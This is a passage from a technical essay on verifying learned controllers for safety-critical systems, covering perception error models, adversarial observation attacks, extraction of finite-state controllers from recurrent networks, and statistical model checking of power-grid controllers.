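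If the state included the lighting, the model in the low-sun example would give the correct 0.015. The same work also bounds the probability of failure on long routes through changing conditions. This requires finding a probability ε such that, if the next stretch fails with probability at most ε under any of the conditions, the same bound holds for the following stretch once the aircraft has completed that one safely. A route of n stretches then fails with probability at most 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ, without assuming that each stretch begins on the centre line.

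This works only for causes that somebody has thought of and labelled. Within each lighting condition, the method still treats errors as independent given the state, so the skid mark remains a problem. One could add to the state whether the last estimate was wrong, and measure from video how errors persist. That requires labelled sequences from many journeys, since a thousand frames of one skid mark are in effect a single observation.

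Another weakness of the confusion matrix is that it averages over all positions in a band. Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, study a car that must brake for an obstacle. In their synthetic test, the probability of detecting it at a distance of x metres is

1 / (1 + e^(0.1(x − 35))).

The detection probability is 0.73 at 25 metres and 0.5 at 35 metres. A model that uses a single value for the whole band overstates this probability at the far end, so the collision probability it computes may be too low.

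Cleaveland and colleagues replace the single figure with an interval for each distance band. They compute a confidence interval from the test data, then widen it at both ends by an estimate of how much the detection probability changes within the band, which they get by fitting a smooth curve to all the data. PRISM then analyses the resulting interval MDP. For a car that starts 50 metres away at 20 metres per second, the calculated range contained the simulated probability of stopping safely at every band width they tried. Without the widening, it did so only for very narrow bands. The guarantee depends on the fitted curve changing at least as much as the true probability does, which it mostly did in their experiments.

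These intervals do not account for correlation. To do so, they would have to contain the error probability after every possible history. In the third row of the table, that means an interval from 0.033 to 0.7, and a bound computed from it would be safe but probably useless.

Some researchers leave error probabilities out of the model. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) analyses TaxiNet's controller and aircraft without the camera and network, and derives the conditions the perception must meet for the aircraft to stay safe. A monitor can check for violations of these conditions during operation. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and Turnquist, 2025) uses test data to bound the size of the perception error with high confidence, and lets the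 bound vary with the system's state. A reachability analysis then covers every error within the bound. If the bound holds throughout a journey, it doesn't matter whether the errors are correlated.

Errors outside the bound remain possible, and they mattered in one experiment. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) uses a model of the perception error to correct the network's estimates while a simulated car drives. All 54 test drives were safe with perfect perception, but only nine were safe with the network's uncorrected estimates. The correction kept those nine safe and made 33 of the other 45 safe. In the remaining 12, the true state lay outside the range that the error model allowed, so the safety theorem did not apply.

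An engineer can also measure the behaviour of the whole system without modelling perception separately. Dong, Zhao and Huang, in *Dependability Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning based Robotics and Autonomous Systems*, recorded 300 runs of a learned robot controller with noise on its laser scanner. They sorted each moment into one-metre bands by distance to the nearest obstacle, then counted the moves between bands to build a small Markov chain. The counts include the effects of sensor errors in those runs. But the coarse states bring back the problem of memory in another form, because the chain doesn't record how the robot got into a band. A robot 1.5 metres from a wall is in more danger if it is approaching the wall than if it is moving away.

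### Deliberately altered observations

An attacker who can change what the controller sees causes errors that don't follow the probabilities in a confusion matrix. *Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies via Model Checking* (Gross, Simão and colleagues, 2022) uses COOL-MC to measure the damage by comparing the failure probabilities under true and altered inputs, as in the bridge test with the false year.

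This measures the effect of one particular attack. To give a guarantee against all attacks up to a given strength, the program allows every action in each state that an attacker could make the network choose, as it does for imprecise bridge grades. The maximum failure probability is then the worst that any such attack can achieve. The policy counts as robust if this maximum exceeds the original failure probability by no more than the user permits.

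At the pump station, a false "both working" signal on a random 10% of days raised the two-day failure probability from 0.0149 to 0.0215. An attacker who can send that signal every day raises it to 0.0975. An attacker who can send it only once will choose the first day, even though the average error rate is the same for either day, because running on the first day and repairing on the second fails with probability 0.0595, compared with 0.0345 for the reverse order.

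The method needs a list of permitted alterations. Such a list is practical for a few whole-number readings, but for a camera it would again have to consist of images.

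## Maintenance under imperfect inspection: controllers with memory

Bridge inspectors miss corrosion and misjudge grades, but Gross's bridge network received the true condition every year. An operator who allows for such errors must decide when to inspect as well as when to repair, and must interpret each report in light of earlier ones.

*Deep reinforcement learning driven inspection and maintenance planning under incomplete information* (Andriotis and Papakonstantinou, 2020) trains controllers for this combined problem. It splits the decisions among several learning agents to keep the number of actions manageable. With one agent for each of Gross's three bridges, each agent would choose among four actions instead of 64 combinations. The paper also sets limits on long-term risk and on the budget. One technique adds whatever a limit depends on, such as the money already spent, to the state.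 Another, Lagrangian relaxation, subtracts a penalty from the reward when the controller is expected to exceed a limit. The trained controllers did better than established maintenance rules. But a penalty steers training towards a limit without proving that the finished controller stays within it, so someone still has to check the controller.

### What a controller can know about hidden damage

A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, is an MDP in which the controller receives an observation instead of the state. The true state still determines what happens next. The program that checks the controller has the whole model, so it can follow the true state.

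From its observations and actions, a controller can work out a belief, which gives each possible state a probability. After action a and observation z, the new belief b′ is

b′(s′) = O(z | s′) · Σ P(s, a, s′) · b(s) / C,

where O(z | s′) is the probability of observing z in state s′, the sum runs over all states s, and C makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose 5% of girders of a certain age have a crack. An inspection reports an existing crack with probability 0.8 and a non-existent one with probability 0.1. If nothing changes between inspections and their errors are independent, the belief develops like this:

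| Reports so far | Probability of a crack |
|---|---|
| (none) | 0.05 |
| crack | 0.30 |
| crack, crack | 0.77 |
| no crack, crack | 0.086 |

In the last three rows, the latest report is "crack", but the probability of a crack ranges from 9% to 77%. An operator who replaces a girder once a crack is more likely than not therefore needs to remember the earlier report.

The belief contains all the information in the history that matters for the decision, so a POMDP can be treated as an MDP whose states are beliefs. Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) point out in *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* that the number of beliefs grows exponentially with the horizon. If each yearly report has two possible values, there are about a million different histories after 20 years. If inspectors grade three bridges from 0 to 9, there are 1,000 possible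 reports a year and up to 10⁶⁰ histories over the same period. When a requirement has no deadline, no algorithm can decide for every POMDP whether some policy meets it.

Some learned controllers do not use beliefs. *An investigation of belief-free DRL and MCTS for inspection and maintenance planning* (2023) examines this approach. A recurrent neural network, for example, updates its memory after each observation, and training determines what this memory records.

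### Two alarms that look the same

Suppose a machine is normal, in alarm or failed, and each step is one day. On the first day of an alarm, the controller waits. The machine then fails with probability 0.1, returns to normal with probability 0.6 and stays in alarm with probability 0.3. If the machine is still in alarm the next day, the controller repairs it, which always restores it to normal.

The action depends on yesterday as well as today, so a chain with a single alarm state has to merge two different situations. An engineer might do this by averaging. Of every 100 first alarms, 30 lead to a second alarm day, which makes 130 alarm days with ten failures among them:

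| Situation | Fails | Returns to normal | Stays in alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| First alarm day (wait) | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Second alarm day (repair) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Both merged | 0.077 | 0.692 | 0.231 |

If an operator requires a machine with a new alarm to have less than an 8% probability of failing by the next day, the merged chain meets the requirement but the real machine does not. The merged chain also gives a 5% probability that a new alarm will still be on two days later, which cannot happen under this controller.

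The mistake is easy to miss because other results from the merged chain are correct. The chain gives the probability that an alarm ends in failure as 0.077/(1 − 0.231) = 0.1, which is the true value. Long-run averages are also correct if the engineer took the proportions from this controller under these conditions. If the controller waited for two days instead of one, all three merged figures would be wrong.

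A safer way to ignore memory is to compute the maximum failure probability over all choices of waiting or repairing, which is an upper bound for every controller, as at the pump station. Always waiting gives this maximum, and an alarm then ends in failure with probability 0.1/(1 − 0.3) = 0.143. This bound is 43% too high for the controller that repairs on the second day.

### Plant and memory in one chain

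The exact solution is to include the memory in the state, as the aircraft study did with the last advisory. The model is then an ordinary Markov chain with four states: normal, first alarm day, second alarm day and failed.

The general form of such a controller is a finite-state controller. It has a finite set of memory nodes, a starting node and two rules. When the controller is in node n and observes z, the first rule gives each action a a probability δ(a | n, z), and the second gives each next node n′ a probability η(n′ | n, z). The plant and the controller together move from the pair (s, n) to the pair (s′, n′) with probability

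η(n′ | n, z) · Σ δ(a | n, z) · P(s, a, s′),

where z is the observation in state s and the sum runs over the actions. (This form assumes that each state determines its observation. A random inspection error can be made part of the state.) The joint chain has at most as many states as the plant has states times the controller has nodes, and Storm or PRISM can analyse it like any other chain.

Recurrent networks do not fit this form because their memory consists of real numbers. Computers store these numbers with finite precision, but the number of possible memory values is still too large to list. The networks that Hudák and colleagues train have a recurrent layer of 32 units, each of which stores two numbers. At 32 bits per number, that gives 2²⁰⁴⁸ possible values, a figure with 617 digits. From a fixed start, the network can reach at most one memory value for each history, so over a horizon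 of 20 steps a program could list all the reachable values if there were two possible reports, but not if there were 1,000.

Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, process earlier inputs again at each step instead of updating a summary of them. Their memory is therefore the stretch of history they can use. If that stretch covers the last ten reports and each report can take 1,000 values, there are 10³⁰ memory states.

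### Extracting a finite-state controller

Researchers have tried to verify recurrent networks directly with constraint solvers. According to *Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for POMDPs Under Temporal Logic Constraints* (Carr, Jansen and Topcu, 2020), the computing time of these methods grows exponentially with the number of variables, and the methods work only for networks with ReLU units. Carr and colleagues instead build a finite-state controller that imitates the network. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes their approach as a loop of extracting, verifying and refining.

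To extract the controller, they insert a small network that rounds the memory. Its B units each output −1, 0 or 1, so the memory can take at most 3ᴮ values. They run the modified network in simulation and build a table of memory updates from the recorded transitions between values. PRISM then analyses the joint chain.

A controller that misses the requirement may have too few memory nodes or be poorly trained. To find out which, Carr and colleagues measure how random the controller's choices are at the pairs of state and memory node that contribute to the violation. If the actions are nearly equally likely, the network has probably not learned what to do, so they train it on more data starting from these states. If the choices are definite but wrong, they allow the controller more memory nodes.

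In a small example of the second case, a controller must reach a target with probability at least 0.9 but cannot tell three states apart. Always going up succeeds with probability 1/3. This choice is deterministic, so the program adds a second memory node, which lets the controller meet the requirement by alternating between up and down.

The experiments used mazes and grids. On a maze with only 38 states, two conventional POMDP solvers ran out of memory, while the extraction took three and a half minutes and produced a five-node controller. In the largest task, with 160,000 states, more than two hours of computation produced a nine-node controller with a 0.98 probability of reaching its goal without hitting an obstacle. Carr and colleagues state that their controllers come within 2% of the optimum, but their figures for the six mazes and grids that a conventional solver could handle show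 an excess cost of about 2% or less in four cases and of 9% and 10% in the other two.

The additional training data has a drawback for inspection planning because it comes from a policy that sees the true state and therefore has no reason to pay for inspections. A network that imitates this policy may learn how to respond to a known crack without learning when to inspect for one.

### Larger models and uncertain ones

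Hudák and colleagues train the recurrent network by reinforcement learning in the POMDP itself, so it can learn to give up some reward for information. They then extract a controller in one of two ways. The first arranges sampled histories in a tree and merges branches whose later actions do not differ significantly. The second trains another network with a fixed number of memory nodes to imitate the original, then queries it for every combination of node and observation to fill in the controller's table completely. Training takes about 23 minutes, and extraction takes two to eight.

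These are the probabilities of success in three tasks, with the second extraction method and three memory nodes:

| Task | States | Conventional solver | Recurrent network, simulated | Extracted controller, verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interception | 130,000 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Evasion | 314,000 | 0.58 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Drone | 520,000 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.58 |

The joint chain for the drone has at most 1.6 million states, which model checkers can easily handle. The extracted controllers lose little performance and clearly beat the conventional solver, though the solver did better on one of the smaller tasks.

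In the first row, the network's success rate rounds to 1.00, which means a failure probability of at most 0.5%. The extracted controller's rate of 0.99 means a failure probability of about 1%, so it may fail at least twice as often as the network. All these failure probabilities would be far too high for a pumping station. Hudák and colleagues did not aim for low ones in training. They gave no negative reward for failure because it usually made the policies too cautious.

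An operator seldom knows exactly how fast a structure deteriorates. Hudák and colleagues represent this kind of uncertainty with a hidden-model POMDP, a finite set of POMDPs with the same states, actions and observations but different probabilities. The controller has no information about which POMDP is the true one. After each extraction, a program finds the POMDP in which the controller performs worst and adds it to the training set. In a drone task with 3,200 variants, the resulting controllers had a success probability of about 0.59 in the worst variant. An earlier method achieved 0.01, but its controllers had no memory because the method's calculations were too slow.

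In some of these tasks, the extracted controller performed much worse than the network, and in one the gap grew as the network improved. When Hudák and colleagues repeated that extraction with continuous memory instead of fixed nodes, the extracted controller matched the network, so the loss came from the limit on memory. It seems that a small controller may leave out more when the network makes better use of its history.

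### A discrete copy of a continuous system

Extraction requires a finite POMDP of the plant. *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction* (Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez, 2021) describes how to learn a finite model from a trained policy and a simulator with continuous states. An encoder network turns each state into a short string of bits, called a latent state. Other networks learn the transition probabilities between latent states and a new policy that chooses actions from the bits alone. Transferring a policy into a simpler one in this way is called distillation.

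Their policies have no memory and see the full state, so the method replaces a continuous state space, not a controller's memory. It is relevant here because, unlike the extraction methods, it has a proven bound on the difference between the model and the real system.

Let L be the transition loss, the average distance between the real and the modelled probabilities of the next latent state. For the discounted probability of failure, in which a failure after t steps counts only γᵗ, the average error over the states that the system visits is at most

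γ · L / (1 − γ).

Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2023), in *Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs*, improved the training, which became up to ten times faster. The distilled policies performed about as well as the original ones and sometimes better. The last column here applies the formula to some of the published losses, with γ = 0.99:

| Task | Latent states | Transition loss | Discounted failure value in the model | Limit on the error |
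|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole | 512 | 0.40 | 0.032 | 40 |
| Swinging up a two-link arm | 8,192 | 0.65 | 0.002 | 64 |
| Landing a spacecraft | 16,384 | 0.13 | 0.070 | 13 |

Two probabilities cannot differ by more than 1, so these limits give no information. Guaranteeing an error of at most 0.01 would require a loss of about 0.0001, which is 1,300 times smaller than the best value in the table. By the formula in the 2021 study, estimating a loss to within 0.0001 with 95% confidence takes about 220 million simulator steps.

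More data would not be enough, however. Measuring L itself would require many samples of the next state from the same starting point, so Delgrange and colleagues measure a larger quantity, the average of 1 minus the modelled probability of the transition that actually occurred. If the system behaves randomly, this stays large even when the model is perfect. At the pump station under repair, it would be

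1 − (0.5² + 0.49² + 0.01²) ≈ 0.51.

The measured limit can therefore be small only if the system's latent transitions are almost deterministic, which they are not in equipment that fails at random.

The discount also makes the result harder to interpret. A value of 0.032 could mean that 3.2% of runs fail immediately, or that every run fails after about 340 steps.

### Which controller has the guarantee

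Model checking the joint chain gives an exact failure probability for the extracted controller. If the operator installs that controller instead of the network, the result applies to the equipment to the extent that the POMDP is correct, including its assumptions about inspection errors. Installing the extracted controller is usually sensible, since it is a table that can run on simple hardware.

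If the operator installs the original network, the result doesn't apply without a further argument. Imagine both controllers facing the same random events. As long as they choose the same actions, the same things happen to both, so

P(network fails) ≤ P(extracted controller fails) + P(the two ever choose differently),

where all three probabilities refer to the same period. Suppose the extracted controller fails within 20 years with probability 2%, and someone has proved that the two differ with probability at most 0.001 at each decision, whatever the history. With one decision a year, the network's failure probability is at most 4%. With a decision every five minutes, the bound reaches 100% within four days.

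Neither Carr and colleagues nor Hudák and colleagues prove such a limit. They compare performance, but two controllers with the same average performance may still act differently in the rare situations that lead to failure. One could instead test whether the two controllers choose the same actions. If they did so throughout 3,700 simulated 20-year runs, the 95% interval for the probability that they differ at some point in a run would end at about 0.001. But one could use the same number of runs to count the network's failures directly, without any extraction.

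### Controllers that keep learning

A controller that keeps training in service changes its weights after each batch of experience. The weights then depend on past observations and actions, so they are a form of memory. An exact chain would have to include them in the state, along with any stored experience that the training algorithm uses. The bridge network has about 820,000 weights, or 26 million bits.

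An operator can instead freeze each new version of the controller, check it, and only then install it. The check of the bridge network took 51 seconds, so an operator could repeat it every night for a model of that size. But the check has to start from the states the plant may be in when the new version takes over, including the contents of the controller's memory.

Suppose the operator of the machine with the alarm installs an update every night that keeps the controller's rule but clears its memory. Each version passes its check, with a probability of 0.1 that an alarm ends in failure. In service, the controller treats every alarm day as the first, so it never makes a repair, and the probability rises to 0.143.

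Guarantees based on a learned model can also stop holding. Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, calls training first and verifying later "computationally brittle" when tasks and surroundings change. His example is a delivery robot that discovers a shortcut through a warehouse. The robot's model is accurate for the main corridor and predicts that the shortcut is safe, but it has no data on the forklifts there. The model's average error stays small while the robot rarely takes the shortcut, but that average becomes irrelevant once the new policy prefers it.

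Delgrange proposes to measure the model's error continuously and to accept an update only if it is an improvement under every model consistent with the data. The proposal is a research agenda without experiments. Existing methods that use this acceptance rule need a lot of data and do not scale to general state spaces. They can also reject good updates, just as the worst-case planner at the pump station left the broken pump unrepaired because the repair record was short.

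A shield restricts the controller's actions, so the policy can change without being checked again. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) shows that shielding is harder when the requirement permits a small probability of failure instead of none. Whether a risky action is acceptable then depends on the risks the controller has already taken, so the shield needs its own memory.

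## Transmission grids: estimating failure rates by simulation

Extracting a finite-state controller helps only if a model checker can also handle the plant. A transmission grid, the high-voltage network that carries electricity from power stations to towns, has far too many states for model checking. Researchers therefore evaluate learned grid controllers by simulation, which easily handles memory and continuous inputs but gives weaker guarantees.

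The main danger is a cascade. When a power line fails, its power shifts to the remaining lines and may overload some of them, which may then fail too. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Multi-Stage Cascading Failure Mitigation* (Meng, Xu and Zhu, 2025) cites Ecuador, where the failure of one line on 19 June 2024 started a cascade that left about 18 million people without power for around three hours.

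### What the controllers observe and switch

Grid operators can relieve an overloaded line by changing how much each power station produces, but this costs money. They can also do it at almost no cost by disconnecting or reconnecting lines, or by splitting a substation so that the lines meeting there no longer all connect to each other. Van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai (2025), in *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning*, explain that existing optimisation methods handle the number of possible combinations of these switching actions poorly.

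In 2019, the French grid operator RTE launched a series of competitions to explore whether reinforcement learning could help operate power grids. RTE provides an open-source simulator for them, Grid2Op, which advances in five-minute steps. The controller never learns the transition probabilities.

Dwivedi, Tajer and colleagues (2024), in *RL for Mitigating Cascading Failures*, trained controllers for two Grid2Op grids with 59 and 186 lines. Each controller can disconnect or reconnect one line at a time or do nothing, so there are 119 possible actions on the smaller grid and 373 on the larger. On the smaller grid, the controller receives 567 numbers, such as the demand at each node and the load on each line, for the current step and each of the five before it. It acts only when some line carries at least 95% of its permitted current.

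Random exploration works badly here because a random switch can quickly black out the grid, and the training run ends. Dwivedi and colleagues therefore used a standard approximation to choose exploratory actions. If line k drops out, the new flow on line j is roughly

Fⱼ + D(j, k) · Fₖ,

where Fⱼ and Fₖ are the flows before the switch and D(j, k) is the share of line k's flow that moves to line j. In training, the controller tried disconnections that, by this formula, relieve the most heavily loaded line without overloading another.

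The tests consisted of 28-day scenarios, 32 for the smaller grid and 34 for the larger. These are the average times until a blackout or the end of the scenario:

| Controller | 59 lines | 186 lines |
|---|---|---|
| Always does nothing | 16.4 days | 15.2 days |
| Only reconnects lines | 16.5 days | 9.8 days |
| Optimisation program | 14.1 days | 13.9 days |
| Learned, random exploration | 20.6 days | 16.7 days |
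| Learned, guided exploration | 23.1 days | 20.0 days |

Dwivedi and colleagues do not give the number of blackouts, but their averages imply a minimum. A blackout can shorten a scenario by at most 28 days, so the best controllers in the table must have had blackouts in at least 6 of the 32 scenarios on the smaller grid and 10 of the 34 on the larger. Unlike human operators, these controllers could not adjust generation.

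Two studies from 2025 start after the first lines have failed. In *Real-Time Cascade Mitigation in Power Systems Using Influence Graph* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2025), the controller receives the status of every line and its load as a fraction of its limit. It then disconnects one more line or does nothing. Disconnecting a working line can stop a cascade because it redirects power. In real cascades, 10 to 20 minutes pass between rounds of failures, which is enough time for a controller to respond.

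In this simulator, a line at ρ times its limit fails with probability 2(ρ − 1) if ρ is between 1 and 1.5, and always fails if ρ is 1.5 or more. Zhou and colleagues compared 1,000 simulated cascades with and without the controller on standard test grids with 14 and 118 nodes. On the larger grid, the controller clearly reduced the number of rounds and the number of failed lines. It only slightly reduced the demand that lost supply, which matters most to consumers. The reward gave lost demand less weight than rounds or failed lines.

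Meng and colleagues train a network to set the output of every generator while up to three shocks, such as an earthquake and its aftershocks, hit the grid. In 1,000 test episodes per grid, the network won 95.5% of episodes on a 14-node grid and 97.8% on a 118-node grid. Running every generator at half power won 85.6% and 97.0%. A win apparently allows some consumers to lose power, because the reward for winning falls with the share of demand lost. Meng and colleagues also report that most of the network's actions were similar, so on the larger grid it may have learned little more than a good fixed setting.

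### Too many states to list

Each line is either connected or disconnected, so the grid with 59 lines has 2⁵⁹ combinations, or about 5.8 × 10¹⁷. A program that checked a million of them per second would need around 18,000 years. The grid with 186 lines has about 10⁵⁶ combinations.

Most of these combinations are irrelevant, since a grid would black out long before it lost half its lines. One could count every state with more than five missing lines as a blackout, much as the railway study did with long sequences of faults. This would leave about 5.5 million combinations, slightly fewer than the number of states in the chain for Mönchengladbach station. Demand is then the larger obstacle, because the smaller grid has 37 loads, and dividing each into only ten levels gives 10³⁷ combinations for every set of connected lines. The controller's action also depends on the five previous steps, which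 multiplies the number of states again.

Enumeration works on a toy grid. Zhou and colleagues modelled one with five nodes and eight lines, held demand and generation constant, and assumed that two particular lines had failed. Each line is either in or out of service, so there are at most 2⁸ = 256 combinations. A program could therefore list every reachable state and compute the best policy, which stops the cascade by disconnecting one more line. COOL-MC could check a neural policy on a grid of this size, but only for one fixed level of demand.

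No published study appears to have probabilistically verified a learned controller for a transmission grid. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* compares tools on aircraft and small control tasks, but not on power grids. *RL2Grid* (2025) provides a benchmark for learned grid operation, and new controllers continue to appear, for example in *Physics Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control* (2026).

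The closest work is probably *Safeguarding Learning-based Control for Smart Energy Systems with Sampling Specifications* (Cheng, Venkataramanan and colleagues, 2023), which deals with the gaps between simulated steps. Suppose no line may stay overloaded for ten minutes, and the simulator records the grid every five. A ten-minute overload covers at least two consecutive records, so a run meets the requirement if no line is overloaded in two consecutive records. This test is stricter than the requirement, since a run with a six-minute overload can fail it. The probability of passing the test, which simulation can estimate, is therefore a lower bound on the probability of meeting the requirement.

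### How many runs an estimate takes

Statistical model checking estimates the probability that a run of a model violates a property. The program simulates n independent random runs, checks the property on each and reports the share p̂ that failed, together with a margin of error ε and the permitted probability δ that the error exceeds ε. It stores only the current run, so it doesn't need memory for every state in the model.

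Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024), in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, review the methods for choosing n. The most common one uses a bound that Okamoto proved in 1959. If p is the true failure probability, then

P(|p̂ − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²).

Requiring the right-hand side to be at most δ gives

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

Estimating a failure rate to within 0.01 at 95% confidence takes ln(40)/0.0002, or about 18,400, simulation runs. The same formula applies to a pump station with three states and to a national grid. Making the error ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many runs.

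Budde and colleagues call this formula sound but inefficient and recommend the exact binomial interval, used above for the pump station's repair records. It needs about 9,700 runs for the same precision in the worst case, and fewer if the failure probability is close to 0 or 1. On the 118-node grid, the interval for the share of episodes lost is 1.4% to 3.3% for the learned controller of Meng and colleagues and 2.0% to 4.3% for the half-power rule. These intervals overlap considerably, so 1,000 episodes are too few to show that the learned controller is better.

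Many tools use methods whose confidence intervals miss the true failure rate more often than the stated confidence level allows. For example, if 1,000 runs contain no failure, the textbook formula based on the normal distribution returns an interval of zero width at zero, while the exact interval extends to 0.0037. The stated confidence also no longer holds if a tool recalculates the interval after every run and stops as soon as it is narrow enough, because the stopping time then depends on the results.

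The runs must also be independent. If a scenario fixes the demand for all 28 days and nothing else in the simulator is random, repeating it adds no information. A tester with 32 such scenarios has at most 32 independent observations, and even if the controller survived all of them, its failure probability could still be as high as 9% at 95% confidence. Reaching 18,400 runs would require a program that generates new scenarios, and the estimate would then depend on how realistic those scenarios are.

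### Runs without a failure

An error of 0.01 is useless if the permitted failure probability is 0.00001. In that case, a tester can count runs without a failure. If the true probability is p, then n independent runs are all free of failures with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To support the claim that p is below 0.00001 at 95% confidence, this must be at most 0.05 for p = 0.00001:

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.00001) ≈ 299,600.

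As a rule of thumb, showing with 95% confidence that a controller's failure rate is below p takes at least 3/p independent simulation runs with no failures. If p is 1 in 100,000, that is 300,000 runs. If one run fails, the requirement rises to about 474,000 runs in total, provided the tester planned for this possibility in advance.

A controller that meets the requirement can easily fail this test. If its true failure probability is 0.000005, half the permitted value, it has only a 22% chance of completing 300,000 runs without a failure. Even a controller with a tenth of the permitted failure probability has only a 74% chance of passing.

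By the same reasoning, demonstrating a rate below one failure in a billion hours, the lower end of the SIL 4 band, takes about three billion hours (342,000 years) of simulated operation without a failure. This assumes that the failure rate is constant. Three billion hours is about 4.5 million scenarios of 28 days each. If each scenario took one minute to simulate, a thousand processors would finish in about three days, but a slower simulator could take years.

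### Deep statistical model checking

Statistical model checking requires a model in which only chance determines what happens next. An MDP also requires a choice of action at each step, which many tools make at random. In *Analyzing neural network behavior through deep statistical model checking*, Gros, Hermanns and colleagues (2022) let the trained network choose instead. At each step, the program passes the current state to the network, receives an action and draws the next state from the MDP's probabilities. This samples the same induced Markov chain that COOL-MC builds in full.

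If the network chooses an action that the model doesn't allow, the run enters a "stalled" state, and the program can also estimate the probability of reaching that state. The bridge simulator replaced such choices with doing nothing, without reporting it, so their number is unknown.

Gros and colleagues tested the method on Racetrack, a simple driving game on a grid. The state is the car's position and velocity, and each of the nine actions changes the velocity by at most one unit in each direction. On the slippery track, an action has no effect with probability 0.2. The networks had two hidden layers of 64 units and received 15 numbers, including the distances to the nearest walls. For every cell of the track, the program estimated the probability of a crash or of reaching the goal for a car starting there at rest, with an error of 0.01 at 95% confidence.

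The crash probability was mostly below 0.1 on the smallest track but exceeded 0.5 across substantial areas of the two larger ones. The maps also showed faults that were not visible in the training statistics. One network's average return rose slightly between 70,000 and 90,000 training episodes, but its probability of reaching the goal from an area near the start fell below 0.25. Another network, which always began its training runs on the starting line of a ring-shaped track, had learned only the lower route and was useless on the upper one.

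In a stress test, Gros and colleagues raised the probability that an action has no effect to 0.5, and the network did badly except near the goal. They also used ordinary model checking to compute the best results any policy could achieve. This showed how much of the risk was unavoidable and how much was due to the network, which simulation alone cannot show.

The confidence level applies to each cell separately. One of the larger tracks covers 30 × 33 cells, so as many as 50 estimates on the map could be wrong by more than 0.01 without contradicting the stated 95%. An engineer who wants 95% confidence in the entire map can divide δ by the number of cells. By Okamoto's formula, this raises the number of runs per cell from about 18,400 to 53,000.

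Gros and colleagues studied larger models by making the grid finer, up to nearly 150 million states. The number of runs per cell hardly increased, although each run took longer. That number depended more on the quality of the policy. Policies that nearly always crashed or nearly always arrived needed the fewest runs because their results varied least. The scalability study still used 158,377 hours of processing time, since it covered many networks and every starting cell.

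Nothing obvious prevents using this method on a power grid. The program only has to run the controller, so the six-step memory of Dwivedi and colleagues' network would not be a problem. The method would need a simulator with realistic random demand and line failures and, if blackouts are rare, a very large number of runs.

### Making rare failures more frequent

Rare-event methods reduce the number of runs by concentrating the simulation on paths that lead towards failure. Importance splitting divides such a path into stages. Recall the basin whose water level starts at 2 and which overflows at 10 unless the level first falls to 0. To overflow, the water must first reach level 3, then 4, and so on, so

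P(overflow) = P(3 before 0, from 2) × P(4 before 0, from 3) × … × P(10 before 0, from 9).

Each of these eight factors lies between 0.38 and 0.43, and their product, the overflow probability, is 0.00093. A program can estimate each factor from 1,000 short runs and multiply the estimates. The result, from 8,000 short runs in total, has a typical error of about 11%. Ordinary simulation would need around 96,000 complete runs for the same precision. With the rim at level 20, the overflow probability is about 1 in 5 million. Estimating it with a typical error of 16% takes 18,000 short runs with this method and 210 million complete runs with ordinary simulation.

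The method doesn't require the transition probabilities, but the program must be able to save a run, including the controller's memory, and restart copies of it with new random events. If a scenario fixes all future demand and nothing else is random, every copy will end the same way.

It also needs a measure of how close the system is to failure. In the basin, the water level is a perfect measure. In a power grid, the number of failed lines is an imperfect one, because losing one critical line during peak demand may be more dangerous than losing three when demand is low. A learned controller makes closeness to failure harder to measure. If the controller responds to an unusual pattern of demand by disconnecting a vital line, the grid may go from no failed lines to a blackout within minutes, without passing through the intermediate stages. The average of many such estimates would still be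 correct, but a single estimate would usually miss these failures and be too low.

Importance sampling changes the probabilities so that failures become more common, then corrects for the change with weights. In Zhou and colleagues' simulator, a line at 1.1 times its limit fails with probability 0.2. A program could raise this probability to 0.5, then multiply the run's weight by 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 if the line fails and by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 if it doesn't. To get an unbiased estimate of the blackout probability, the program adds up the weights of the runs that end in a blackout and divides the sum by the total number of runs.

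This requires the true probability of every random event whose probability the program changes. Zhou and colleagues' simulator specifies the probabilities of line failures, but recorded demand data don't include probabilities. The estimates can also be misleading if the new probabilities make harmless failures more frequent and dangerous ones less frequent. A few very rare runs then have enormous weights, and most estimates will not include any of those runs, so they will look precise but be far too low.

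### Sampling error and model error

At the pump station, model checking gives a two-day failure probability of 0.0149 when the station starts with one working pump and constant repair. With 18,400 simulated runs, a typical 95% interval would extend from about 0.013 to 0.017, and up to one interval in 20 would miss the true value. Exhaustive checking removes this sampling uncertainty. It can also find the highest failure probability across the choices that the model leaves open, such as whether an operator follows the controller's advice. A simulator needs a rule for making each of these choices, and its estimate applies only to that rule.

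Neither exhaustive checking nor any number of simulated runs can detect an error in the model itself. For example, if the real daily failure probability under repair is 0.02 instead of the modeled 0.01, the station fails within two days with probability 0.0296, and neither method would reveal it.

Omissions from the simulator matter more when the failure probability is smaller. Suppose a grid simulator omits a fault, such as an error in the protection software of several substations, that causes a blackout in one of 10,000 real episodes. A controller could pass 300,000 simulated episodes without a failure, and the tester would report a probability below 0.00001 when the true value is at least ten times as high. To verify a rate of one failure in a billion hours, the simulator would have to include every cause of blackouts that occurs even once in 114,000 years. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge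 that every cascade model simplifies how failures spread, and suggest calibrating theirs with historical outage data. Such data can improve the estimates for common line failures, but they cover far too short a period to confirm a rate this low.

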